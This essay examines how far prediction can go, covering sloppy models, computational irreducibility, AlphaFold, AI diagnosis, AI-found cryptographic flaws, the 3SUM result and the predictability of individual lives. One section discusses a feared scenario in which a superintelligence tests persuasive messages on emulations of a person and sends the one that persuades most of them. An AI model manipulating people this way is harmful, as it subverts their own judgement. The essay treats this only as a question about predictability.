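A model is called sloppy if its predictions depend almost entirely on a few combinations of its parameters. Suppose a sample contains one gram each of two radioactive substances, which decay at rates of 1.0 and 1.2 per hour. After an hour, 0.669 grams remain. Raising the first rate by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 would change this only to 0.666 grams, but raising both by 0.1 would change it to 0.605 grams. Someone who weighs the whole sample can therefore learn the sum of the two rates quite accurately while knowing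 little about either one. They can still predict the weight at other times, because that also depends mainly on the sum.

To find the important combinations in larger models, researchers use the Fisher information matrix. For a model fitted to measurements with equal random errors, the entry for parameters i and j is

Σ (∂y/∂θᵢ)(∂y/∂θⱼ),

where θ stands for the parameters, y for the model's predictions, and the sum runs over all the measurements. Each eigenvalue of the matrix shows how strongly the predictions respond to one combination of parameters. In sloppy models, each eigenvalue is smaller than the one before by a roughly constant factor. Machta and colleagues found ranges of more than 10^10 between the largest and smallest. At that ratio, estimating the least important combination takes 10 billion times as much data as estimating the most important one, but it also has 100,000 times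 less effect on the system's behaviour.

*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) describes how to turn a sloppy model into a simple one. The method finds the least important combination of parameters, pushes it to an extreme value such as zero or infinity, fits the simplified model to the original, and repeats. It reduced a model of how cells respond to a growth signal from 29 equations with 48 parameters to 6 equations with 12. The smaller model fitted the same data and made the same predictions. One of its 12 parameters combined seven of the original ones, so a biologist could predict the cell's response without knowing any of those seven separately.

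This simplicity depends on what people measure and what they want to predict. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) points out that a model of a cell is no longer sloppy if each experiment isolates a single parameter. A simple model of the cell's overall behaviour also may not show what happens when a drug stops one particular protein from working.

Transtrum and colleagues also ask whether science succeeds partly because people study the subjects in which human brains can see patterns and avoid the rest. They think this selection effect can't explain the simplicity of physics, which doesn't depend on how brains work, but they leave the question open for biology and economics. If there is such an effect, the record of science is a poor guide to the subjects people have avoided. Some of those may have patterns that a different kind of mind could find, and others may have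 none.

### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert proved that all learning methods do equally well on new cases when averaged over every possible world. This "no-free-lunch" theorem for machine learning seems to show that no reasoner could be good at prediction in general. Wolpert and William Macready published a similar theorem for optimisation the following year.

There are 1,024 possible records of whether it rained on each of ten days. Once the first nine days are known, exactly two records remain possible, one in which the tenth day is wet and one in which it is dry. Any rule for predicting the tenth day from the first nine is therefore right in exactly half of the 1,024 cases, whether the rule is "expect the same weather as yesterday", "expect the opposite", or one devised by a superintelligence.

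The theorem is correct, but its average gives equal weight to every possible world, and nearly all of these are noise. No compression method can shorten even one in a thousand strings of ones and zeros by more than ten digits, because there are too few shorter strings to represent them. A learner that works only in worlds with patterns therefore gains almost nothing in this average, though it may do very well in our world.

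Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argue in *Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?* (2017) that physical laws tend to be symmetric, involve only simple equations, and link each thing directly only to its neighbours. The last property alone can greatly reduce how many numbers we need to describe a system. Giving the probability of every state of 100 switches generally takes about 10^30 numbers, but if the switches are in a row and each one directly affects only the next, about 200 are enough.

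Micah Goldblum and colleagues tested the reply on learning systems in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). They found that neural networks designed for images could find patterns in tables of data unrelated to images, and that language models assigned higher probability to simple sequences than to complex ones even before training. So a general bias toward simplicity seems to help across very different real problems, which would be surprising if those problems were typical of the ones Wolpert averaged over.

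The no-free-lunch theorems therefore don't set a limit on intelligence in the actual world. But the reply doesn't show that every important question has a simple answer, because a world with simple laws can still produce events that are hard to predict, such as lottery draws.

### Computational irreducibility

Simple laws can also have consequences that take a very long time to work out. Stephen Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, in which a fixed rule determines each row of black and white cells from the row above alone. Both of the following examples start with a row that has a single black cell.

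Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. The rule has a shortcut because its patterns add up. Starting with two black cells gives the same result as running each one separately and combining the two pictures, with a cell black if it is black in exactly one of them. A single black cell produces Pascal's triangle, with odd numbers black and even numbers white. Entry k in row n is black if, when both numbers are written in binary, n has a 1 everywhere that k does. In row 5 (binary 101), entry 1 (001) is black and entry 2 (010) is white. Finding the colour of an entry in row one million this way takes about 20 comparisons, while drawing the pattern down to that row means filling in about a trillion cells.

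Rule 30 differs only slightly. A cell becomes black if exactly one of two conditions held on the previous step: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. Condrey (2026) explains in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that the "at least one" step destroys the additive property because it gives the same result for one black cell as for two. The column beneath the starting cell begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and looks random from then on. Wolfram (2019) reported in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that the column doesn't settle into a repeating pattern in the first billion steps.

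Nobody has found a shortcut for this column or proved that there isn't one. Wolfram offered $10,000 for an answer to each of three questions, listed in Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest*: whether the column ever starts to repeat, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes an effort at least proportional to n. Condrey proved that the column can't become all black or all white forever, but longer repeating patterns remain possible. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some very simple shortcuts. A machine with a fixed memory that read the binary digits of n, starting from the last, would need at least 8,191 internal states to give the right colour every time. For Rule 90, a machine that reads the digits of n and k side by side needs only two states.

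Failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. For decades, many computer scientists accepted the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved it. A disproof would remove a limit that experts had relied on, though it wouldn't make the puzzles easy.

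Wolfram argues that even irreducible systems always contain infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", meaning questions about the system that have quick answers. In Rule 30, the outermost cell on the right is black in every row, and the cell just inside it alternates between black and white. The cells at any fixed distance from that edge also follow a repeating pattern, so we can predict them a trillion rows ahead. Wolfram thinks science is largely the search for such pockets, and he counts the gas law as one. His argument doesn't guarantee that the pockets will include the questions people care about, such as whether a particular drug will cure a patient.

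### Can anyone model a mind?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further than Wolfram. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), they argue that human-level AI is impossible because nobody can model complex systems mathematically well enough to predict them. Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) sets out their argument. A machine as intelligent as a human would need software that copies the human mind and brain, which would require a mathematical model that predicts what the brain does. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no such model can exist, because the brain is a complex system.

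They defend the last step by arguing that a complex system's behaviour depends on its long history and that averaging over its parts loses information. They argue that even an approximate model must fail, because its results will diverge exponentially from reality.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that nobody knows how to build such models. They offer no proof comparable to Alan Turing's, which showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They often limit their claim to "known" or "existing" mathematics, and when they say that new mathematics won't help, they rely on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also argues that AI needs only to do what minds do, about as well as people do it, which doesn't require a perfect copy of a brain. People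 manage with very incomplete models of the world. He cites the physicist Frank Wilczek's example of a balloonist, who doesn't need to track the atoms in the hot air.

Rapaport's reply seems right, and the earlier examples add to it. Averaging loses information about a gas too, but not the information that determines its pressure. Errors that grow exponentially limit how far ahead a model can predict, but they don't make it useless. Weather models have this problem and still give good forecasts for a week.

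Landgrebe and Smith also made a claim that was easier to test. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport noted in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already did this, although he doubted that it understood what it was saying. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, and none depends on a model of a human brain. Landgrebe and Smith may still be right that nobody could predict one person's exact thoughts far in advance, but a machine doesn't have to do that to be intelligent.

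### How much can a reasoner learn from a falling apple?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky takes almost the opposite view. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humanity has an average IQ of 140 and receives a message from another universe through flickering stars, at one bit per second. The message is something like a film, and from a few frames people work out the physics of the senders' universe. They eventually outwit the senders. The humans represent a fast-thinking AI, and the slow aliens represent us.

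Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, and would be seriously considering it, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

His argument rests on how much information a picture could contain. A yes-or-no answer can halve the possibilities, so the answers to 20 well-chosen questions can pick out one hypothesis from a million. The basic laws of physics might fit into a few thousand bits, while one webcam image contains millions. An ideal reasoner could start by giving each hypothesis a weight that halves with every extra bit needed to state it, then discard those that don't fit the images.

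The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied by asking what the frames would reveal. Two frames of an apple that turns as it falls might suggest a solid object moving in three dimensions, because the marks near its centre shift further than those near its edge. Three frames would give a value for its acceleration. An apple dropped from rest falls 4.9 centimetres in the first tenth of a second and 19.6 in the first two tenths. But a constant acceleration can be fitted to any three positions, so testing whether the acceleration is constant would take a fourth frame. If it is, that frame should show a fall of 44.1 centimetres. Without knowing the size of the apple or the time between frames, the reasoner also couldn't convert its result into metres and seconds.

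The frames would not show that masses attract each other. If nothing else acted on them, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds because of their mutual attraction. (titotal gives a figure more than ten times smaller, but the conclusion is the same.) If each pixel covers a millimetre, that is about a millionth of a pixel, and even a slight breeze would hide it. The apples would seem to fall side by side without attracting each other. To explain their fall with Newton's law of gravity, the reasoner would have to assume an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as an apple. "Everything accelerates downwards" is a much simpler hypothesis and fits just as well.

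More frames wouldn't help. The evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio

P(frames | A) / P(frames | B),

which compares how probable each hypothesis makes the frames. If both predict the same frames, the ratio is 1, and a million more frames will leave the odds where they started. General relativity itself implies that this problem is unavoidable here, because it says that a small room resting on a planet is indistinguishable from one inside an accelerating rocket. The evidence that first favoured Einstein over Newton came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit, for example, shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts.

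Yudkowsky could answer that he only said the AI would consider general relativity, and a powerful enough reasoner might well include it in a long list of possible theories. But the reasoner would have no way to pick general relativity out from the list, so it couldn't rely on the theory for anything.

His argument is stronger when the data do contain the answer. titotal agrees that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same experimental results. The weather networks, for example, learned to forecast from a far shorter record than researchers had once thought necessary. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins have also found patterns in existing data that biologists couldn't use unaided. A superintelligence would start with humanity's scientific records rather than three frames of an apple, so its advantage would depend on how many open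 questions could be answered from those records and how quickly it could run experiments to answer the rest.

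## Which important fields have yielded to computation, and which have resisted?

Several fields now give some idea of how much a powerful reasoner can learn from existing records, and where it must wait for new experiments. Four questions help to compare them. Are the rules behind the outcome stable, so that patterns in old data still hold? Is there plenty of data? Is a proposed answer easy to check? And how large was the gain over what people could already do?

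### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids, but measuring the shape of a single protein can take months or years, so they have long wanted to calculate the shape from the order.

In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that finding a protein's folded shape by trying every possible shape looks hopeless. A chain of 100 amino acids has 99 links, and each link has two angles that can vary. If each angle had only three possible settings, the chain could take 3^198, or about 3 × 10^94, different shapes. Trying ten trillion of them a second would take about 10^74 years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

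Levinthal concluded that proteins don't search at random. The number of possible answers is a poor guide to how hard a problem is, because counting them treats a nearly correct answer as no better than a completely wrong one. A thief opening a lock with 198 dials, each with three settings, might need 3^198 attempts if nothing happens until every dial is right. If each dial clicks at the right setting, 594 attempts are enough. Folding is somewhere between the two, because short stretches of the chain tend to lose energy as they approach their final arrangement. In 1992 Robert Zwanzig and colleagues showed with a simple model that even a small energy penalty for wrong local arrangements would cut the folding time from Levinthal's figure to a realistic one.

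AlphaFold, a neural network built by the AI company DeepMind, predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. It learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured and placed in a public archive over half a century. It also compares the slightly different versions of a protein that related species have evolved. If two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a change in one often spoils the fit unless the other changes too, so positions that vary together across species are probably neighbours. AlphaFold uses many such clues to build a shape in which the likely neighbours are close together.

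Predictions of protein structure were easy to check because of CASP, a contest researchers have held every two years since 1994. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, by John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind, reports a median error along the protein's backbone of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

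AlphaFold solved a narrower problem than predicting how proteins behave. It normally predicts one shape for a protein, but many proteins switch between several as they work. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape at all, which is one reason DeepMind's first survey of human proteins gave confident positions for only 58 percent of the amino acids. A single mutation can also make a protein unstable even though AlphaFold predicts almost the same shape. Later versions added DNA and drug-like molecules, but knowing that a drug fits a protein is far from enough to predict what it will do in a patient.

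### Medical diagnosis

Diseases follow fairly stable rules, and medicine has enormous written records. But a diagnosis can be hard to check, because doctors may learn whether it was right only after surgery or months of treatment. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that avoided this problem by using cases that doctors had already solved.

The study tested a system called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, also described the test. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the published case doesn't mention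 a test, this model invents a result consistent with the rest of the file, because a reply of "not available" would suggest that the test was irrelevant. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found none that revealed the diagnosis. Another model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct because the treatment would be much the same as for the correct diagnosis.

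MAI-DxO is a single language model playing a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and another argues against the leading diagnosis.

According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system and the physicians scored as follows:

| | Difficult journal cases | More typical emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
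| Physicians | 36% with reference works, 22% without | 47% |

Reference works closed nearly a quarter of the gap between the unaided physicians and the AI (14 of 61 points), so some of the AI's advantage probably came from knowing the literature on rare diseases rather than from better reasoning. Most of the system's ability also seems to come from the underlying language model. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model reached 78.6 percent without the panel, and the panel's main benefit was matching that accuracy at less than a third of the cost.

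The study doesn't measure how much room there is to improve on hospital diagnosis, because its physicians were generalists working alone, and a hospital would usually bring in specialists for cases this hard. The journal cases also date from 2017 to 2025, so a language model may have read some of the answers in training. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases partly to guard against this.

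The test also used only cases that ended in a definite diagnosis, so the information needed to reach it was obtainable. In ordinary practice, some patients recover or die before anyone finds out what was wrong, and some diseases can't be detected until late. Irreducible uncertainty is therefore probably greater in a real clinic than in this test. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

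### Cryptography

Cipher designers try to make prediction impossible. The rules are public and fixed, and an attacker can produce as many examples as they like, but without the secret key they should find no pattern. Nobody can prove this for most ciphers in use. Ciphers earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026).

On 5 December 2026 the two companies announced that tests of their unreleased AI models had turned up flaws in part of the internet's cryptography. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards, which use different mathematics. They are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how much faster the new attacks are than the old ones.

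In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK result is much easier to check. The attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. The AES result modestly speeds up an attack that is still too slow to run, so checking it requires a proof. Even if a computer checks the proof, a human expert often has to confirm that the theorem it proves is the intended one.

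These discoveries are strong evidence that people miss exploitable structure even where they have good reason to look for it, since experts had studied the ciphers for flaws and missed these. The discoveries are weaker evidence about how common such structure is, because companies announce the schemes their models break and have less reason to list the ones their models fail to break. If a cipher has no flaw, even a superintelligence could do no better than guess the key.

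### A famous limit falls, with little practical gain

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The list −9, −4, 1, 3, 8, 12 contains three such numbers, since −9 + 1 + 8 = 0. The textbook method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and looks for two others by starting at both ends. If the total of the three is too low, it moves the lower end up, and if too high, it moves the upper end down. For a list of n numbers, this takes about n steps per number, or about n² in all.

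For decades researchers improved on this only by factors related to the logarithm of n. Many came to assume that no method could have an exponent below 2. They called this the 3SUM hypothesis and used it to argue that dozens of other problems were also hard.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened it. Claude also verified the main results with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

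The new method relies on an earlier proof that a fast way of finding triangles in certain networks would also give a fast way of solving 3SUM. Researchers had taken this as a sign that the triangle problem must be hard. Claude found a fast method for a lopsided version of the triangle problem by adapting a 1982 technique for multiplying tables of numbers so that it skips most of the work on unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed.

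In theory, the new method is faster than the old one by a factor of

n² / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008.

For a billion numbers this is e^(0.0008 × 20.7), or about 1.017, a speed-up of 1.7 percent. The new method would be twice as fast as the old one only for a list of at least 2^1250 numbers. That is about 10^376, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. These figures also leave out constant factors, meaning any fixed multiple by which one method's steps take longer than the other's. The new method is much more complicated, so it would probably be slower at any realistic size.

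Later versions may do better, as happened with multiplying square tables of numbers. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent for that problem from 3 to 2.81 in 1969, and others have since brought it below 2.372. Any method for 3SUM has to read the whole list, so its exponent can't fall below 1. Nobody knows where between 1 and 1.9992 the true limit is. If it is close to 1.9992, even a superintelligence could barely lower the exponent further.

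### How cells respond to genetic changes

Many drugs work by changing the activity of a particular gene or of the protein it produces. If biologists could predict how a cell would respond to such a change, they could test far more ideas on a computer. They can already measure the activity of thousands of genes in a single cell, and several groups have trained large neural networks on millions of these measurements.

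*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders, 2025) compared seven such networks with very simple baselines. One test used an experiment on human leukaemia cells in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks trained on all the single changes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The baseline added the two genes' separate effects. If raising gene A increased some reading by 3 units and raising gene B increased it by 1, the baseline predicted an increase of 4 for the pair. All seven networks made larger errors than this baseline.

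The networks also had to predict the effects of changing genes that nobody had changed in the training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a prediction based on the average effect of the changes they had trained on. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped very little, while training on genetic changes in another type of cell helped more. This makes sense, because undisturbed cells show which genes are active together but not which ones cause the others to change.

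However, the choice of score can hide what a model has learned. Suppose a change affects 20 of 1,000 genes, each by 1 unit. Predicting no change gives a total squared error of 20. A network that predicts those 20 genes perfectly but is wrong by 0.2 on each of the other 980 scores worse, with a total squared error of 39.2.

Researchers at the company Shift Bioscience raised an objection of this kind later in 2025, in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They used metrics that better separate informative predictions from uninformative ones, and found that neural networks beat baselines such as the average effect. Both findings can be true. The networks may have learned something about cells, but the sum of two measured effects is harder to beat than an average because it uses laboratory results for the genes in question.

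The rules are less stable in cells than in protein folding, since the same genetic change can have different effects in a liver cell and a nerve cell. The data are also less informative than their volume suggests, because the usual measurement destroys the cell and so prevents biologists from comparing the same cell before and after a change. The 2025 results therefore can't show whether cells are too complex to predict or whether biologists had not yet run enough of the right experiments.

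### Clinical trials

Drug companies have strong reasons to predict which drugs will work, but they are often wrong. The industry group BIO calculated from trials between 2011 and 2020 that only about 8 percent of drugs that enter human testing win approval. Drugs fail most often in the second of the three usual phases, where companies first seriously test whether a drug helps patients. Only 29 percent of the drugs that reach this phase get past it.

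Some of this uncertainty can clearly be reduced. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence already linked their target to the disease. In 2019 Andrew Lo and colleagues trained a program to predict approval from the records of thousands of drugs. Given one drug that won approval and one that didn't, it ranked the approved one higher about 78 percent of the time for drugs in phase two and 81 percent for those in phase three. Guessing would give 50 percent. But its most useful clues included the sponsor's track record and how quickly a trial recruited patients, which can help predict approval without explaining why a drug works.

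AI has also helped to design drugs. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed early results in 2024 and found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs had passed phase one, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In phase two about 40 percent had passed, which is close to the historical average given the small number of drugs tested. AI therefore seemed better at designing safe molecules than at choosing ones that treat disease. All these studies predate the models of 2026, and drugs designed with those models will take years to go through trials.

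Even perfect biological knowledge would leave some error in forecasts of drug trials. Companies often plan a trial so that an effective drug has a 90 percent chance of showing a clear benefit. In the other 10 percent of cases, chance differences between the patients who receive the drug and those who don't hide the benefit. A forecaster who knew that the drug worked should therefore give the trial a 0.9 probability of success, and would have an expected Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, which only a larger trial could reduce.

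### What limits the returns to intelligence?

The four questions give different answers for each field:

| Field | Stable rules? | Plentiful data? | Cheap to check? | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Yes | Yes, after 50 years of measurement | Yes, against unpublished structures | Very large |
| Diagnosis | Mostly | Yes | Only for solved cases | Large over generalists, unknown over specialists |
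| Cryptography | Yes | As much as needed | Often | Secret, but enough to speed up replacement |
| 3SUM | Yes | None needed | Yes, with a proof checker | Under 2 percent for a billion numbers |
| Cell responses | Vary with the type of cell | Few deliberate changes | No, needs experiments | Little or none in the main 2025 comparison |
| Clinical trials | Vary between patients | Limited | No, takes years | Moderate |

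Any structure in a field seems much easier to find when the rules are stable and answers are quick to check. But 3SUM shows that the structure may still not be very useful.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offers a more general account in a passage of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). He observes that an air force gains little from hiring more pilots if it has run out of planes. He thinks we should likewise ask how much extra intelligence helps when something else is in short supply.

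Amodei names five things that could limit a very intelligent system. Experiments take time, because cells and animals grow at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists need results that today's accelerators can't provide. Some systems are intrinsically complex, such as three bodies moving chaotically under each other's gravity. People impose limits through laws, habits and reluctance to change. Physical laws also impose limits, such as how fast a signal can travel.

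Slow experiments and missing data explain most of the difference between the biological cases. AlphaFold could learn from structures that laboratories had spent decades collecting, while the cell networks had few deliberate genetic changes to learn from. Human limits matter more after a discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI expect replacing the affected cryptography in their own systems to take until the first half of 2027, and they call that schedule aggressive. Physical law doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle in any of the six cases.

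The 3SUM problem has simple rules, needs no experiments, and nobody is blocking progress on it, yet the gain was tiny. The list of obstacles may therefore need a mathematical one, since some problems may require a minimum number of steps.

Intrinsic complexity is the hardest of Amodei's limits to test, because a field that is too complex to predict looks much like one that lacks the right data. Someone could easily have concluded from Levinthal's count of possible protein shapes that protein structure was too complex to calculate. So the failure of current methods on cells is only weak evidence that better methods would fail too.

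Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits in time, and predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10. He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and points out that the first Covid vaccines got through in less than a year. Larger effects take fewer patients to detect. If half of all patients recover without treatment, a trial needs, under common statistical standards, about 1,560 patients in each group to detect a drug that raises recovery to 55 percent, but about 36 to detect one that raises it to 80 percent. A superintelligence that designed much better drugs would therefore need smaller trials, although it would still take ten years to detect side effects that take that long to appear.

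In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy Lee doubts that a machine could avoid slow experiments by simulating the world. He argues that an accurate simulation needs a lot of real-world data. Readers in a discussion at Understanding AI give the example of a rocket. No computer could simulate a launch atom by atom, so engineers have to simplify, and they can only find out whether they simplified correctly with a physical test. A supplier might also deliver a part that differs from its specification, so that the simulation no longer matches the real rocket. Critics in the same discussion reply that engineers get a new skyscraper design right the first time by relying on models and data from the past, without having to watch prototypes collapse.

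Lee's argument fits biology well but doesn't apply to mathematics, where a computer can follow the rules exactly. Even AlphaFold, which doesn't simulate folding, needed a large archive of measurements. But that archive already existed, as did the one used to train neural networks to forecast weather, which supports the critics. So the need for real-world data slows a superintelligence only where people haven't already collected enough.

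Skyscraper design has yielded to computation because engineers have tested steel and concrete for over a century, and the parts behave in much the same way in every building. Genes are harder to model from separate tests, since the effect of one can depend on the activity of others. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form roughly 200 million pairs. One leukaemia experiment tested 124 of those pairs in one type of cell. No laboratory could test every pair in every type of cell, but a superintelligence might need only a small fraction of those tests if it could work out which would reveal the most about the rest.

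## How far can individual people be predicted or influenced?

How predictable someone is depends on how much detail the forecast needs. Biologists struggle to predict how a single cell will respond to a genetic change, and a human brain contains about 86 billion neurons that constantly affect one another. But most people can still guess where a colleague will be at eleven o'clock next Tuesday.

### Chaos in the brain

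AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments that found chaos in nervous systems at several scales. Small differences doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds in a network of guinea pig neurons, and every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in recordings of whole human brains during epileptic seizures.

AI Impacts concludes that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would match the original for no more than a second. The horizon formula suggests that this limit is roughly right for the fast networks but too short for the slower ones. If a copy is accurate to one part in a billion, its errors can double about 30 times before they are as large as the brain activity. That takes less than a third of a second at the guinea pig rate, and 9 to 15 seconds at the seizure rate. At either rate, the copy couldn't predict exactly what the person will say tomorrow.

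The evidence for chaos is weaker in healthy brains. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary recordings from electrodes on the scalp show chaos or only noise. The same neurons can switch between chaotic and regular behaviour. In rabbits, the neurons that process smells normally fire chaotically but settle into a regular rhythm when the rabbit encounters a smell it has learned.

AI Impacts accepts that much of human behaviour is predictable, and gives three reasons. The parts of the brain that control a particular action may not behave chaotically. Even if they do, their average activity may still be stable. People can also predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because their brains are so similar.

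A simulation described by RIKEN (2024), a Japanese research institute, shows how averages can be informative when details are not. Two researchers gave a chaotic network information about an object's location, with one neuron representing north, another north-east, and so on. Which neuron was firing changed irregularly from moment to moment, but how often each one fired over time still carried information about the location.

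Habits are also predictable because the world corrects small deviations. A commuter who spends an extra minute looking for her keys may miss the 8:10 train, but she catches the 8:20 and is still at her desk by nine. In 2010 Chaoming Song and colleagues studied the mobile phone records of 50,000 people. They estimated that an ideal method could predict which phone mast a person was near up to 93 percent of the time, largely because people keep returning to the same few places.

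### Could a copy of a brain help a manipulator?

Whole brain emulation means simulating a particular person's brain on a computer. It would be much easier if the simulation could ignore molecules and treat each neuron as a simple unit, but that works only if the finer details average out. AI Impacts doubts that they always do. It notes that by 2023, partly for lack of funding, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm *C. elegans*, even though biologists had known how its 302 neurons connect since 1986.

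Some people fear that a superintelligence could emulate someone, try out thousands of messages on the emulation, and send the one that worked. AI Impacts replies that this would be impossible if people can't be emulated. But the manipulator may not need an exact copy. Forecasters can get useful odds of rain from 50 runs of a weather model, even though no single run matches the real weather for long. A manipulator could similarly try each message on a thousand slightly different emulations and send the one that persuaded the most of them. AI Impacts accepts that predicting odds this way might be possible, but warns that the odds could also change chaotically. Chaos is therefore a stronger argument against predicting someone's exact words than against estimating how likely they are to say yes.

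### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known attempt to measure how well individual lives can be predicted. It was a contest that used data from a long-running study of families with children born in large American cities around 2000. The 160 teams received nearly 13,000 variables about each of some 4,000 families, covering the child's birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen.

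The organisers scored the predictions with R², on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The sociologist Matthew Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that the best models scored about 0.2 for the child's school grades and the household's material hardship. They scored close to 0 for the child's grit (perseverance), eviction, a parent losing a job and a parent joining a training programme. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error is only about a tenth smaller than it would be from predicting the average.

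The best models were only slightly better than a simple one that used four variables chosen by an expert. Accuracy depended much more on the family than on the method, since nearly every team made poor predictions for the same children. Salganik had expected machine learning to do much better, and doubted that any other method would predict well from the same data.

R² can make forecasts of rare events look less useful than they are. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*, only 6 percent of the families in the training data had been evicted. Suppose a model correctly separated the tenth of families with a 24 percent risk of eviction from the rest, who had a 4 percent risk. Its R² would be only about 0.06, but a charity with limited money could use the model to find families at four times the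 average risk.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, they used data on the same families to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

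The most predictable outcomes mostly change slowly, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53). For income, a model with one variable did as well as the best complex one. Scores that combined several survey answers were easier to predict than single answers, with a median of 0.06 against 0.02, probably because combining answers cancelled out some of the chance variation. Cantrell and colleagues used only standard methods and about 2,100 families, so newer methods or more data might give better predictions.

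### Missing data or chance?

The sociologist Sara McLanahan, who helped run the contest, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that the explanation was either that luck plays a major part in people's lives or that social scientists were missing some important variables. To investigate, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had much better or worse grades than the best model predicted.

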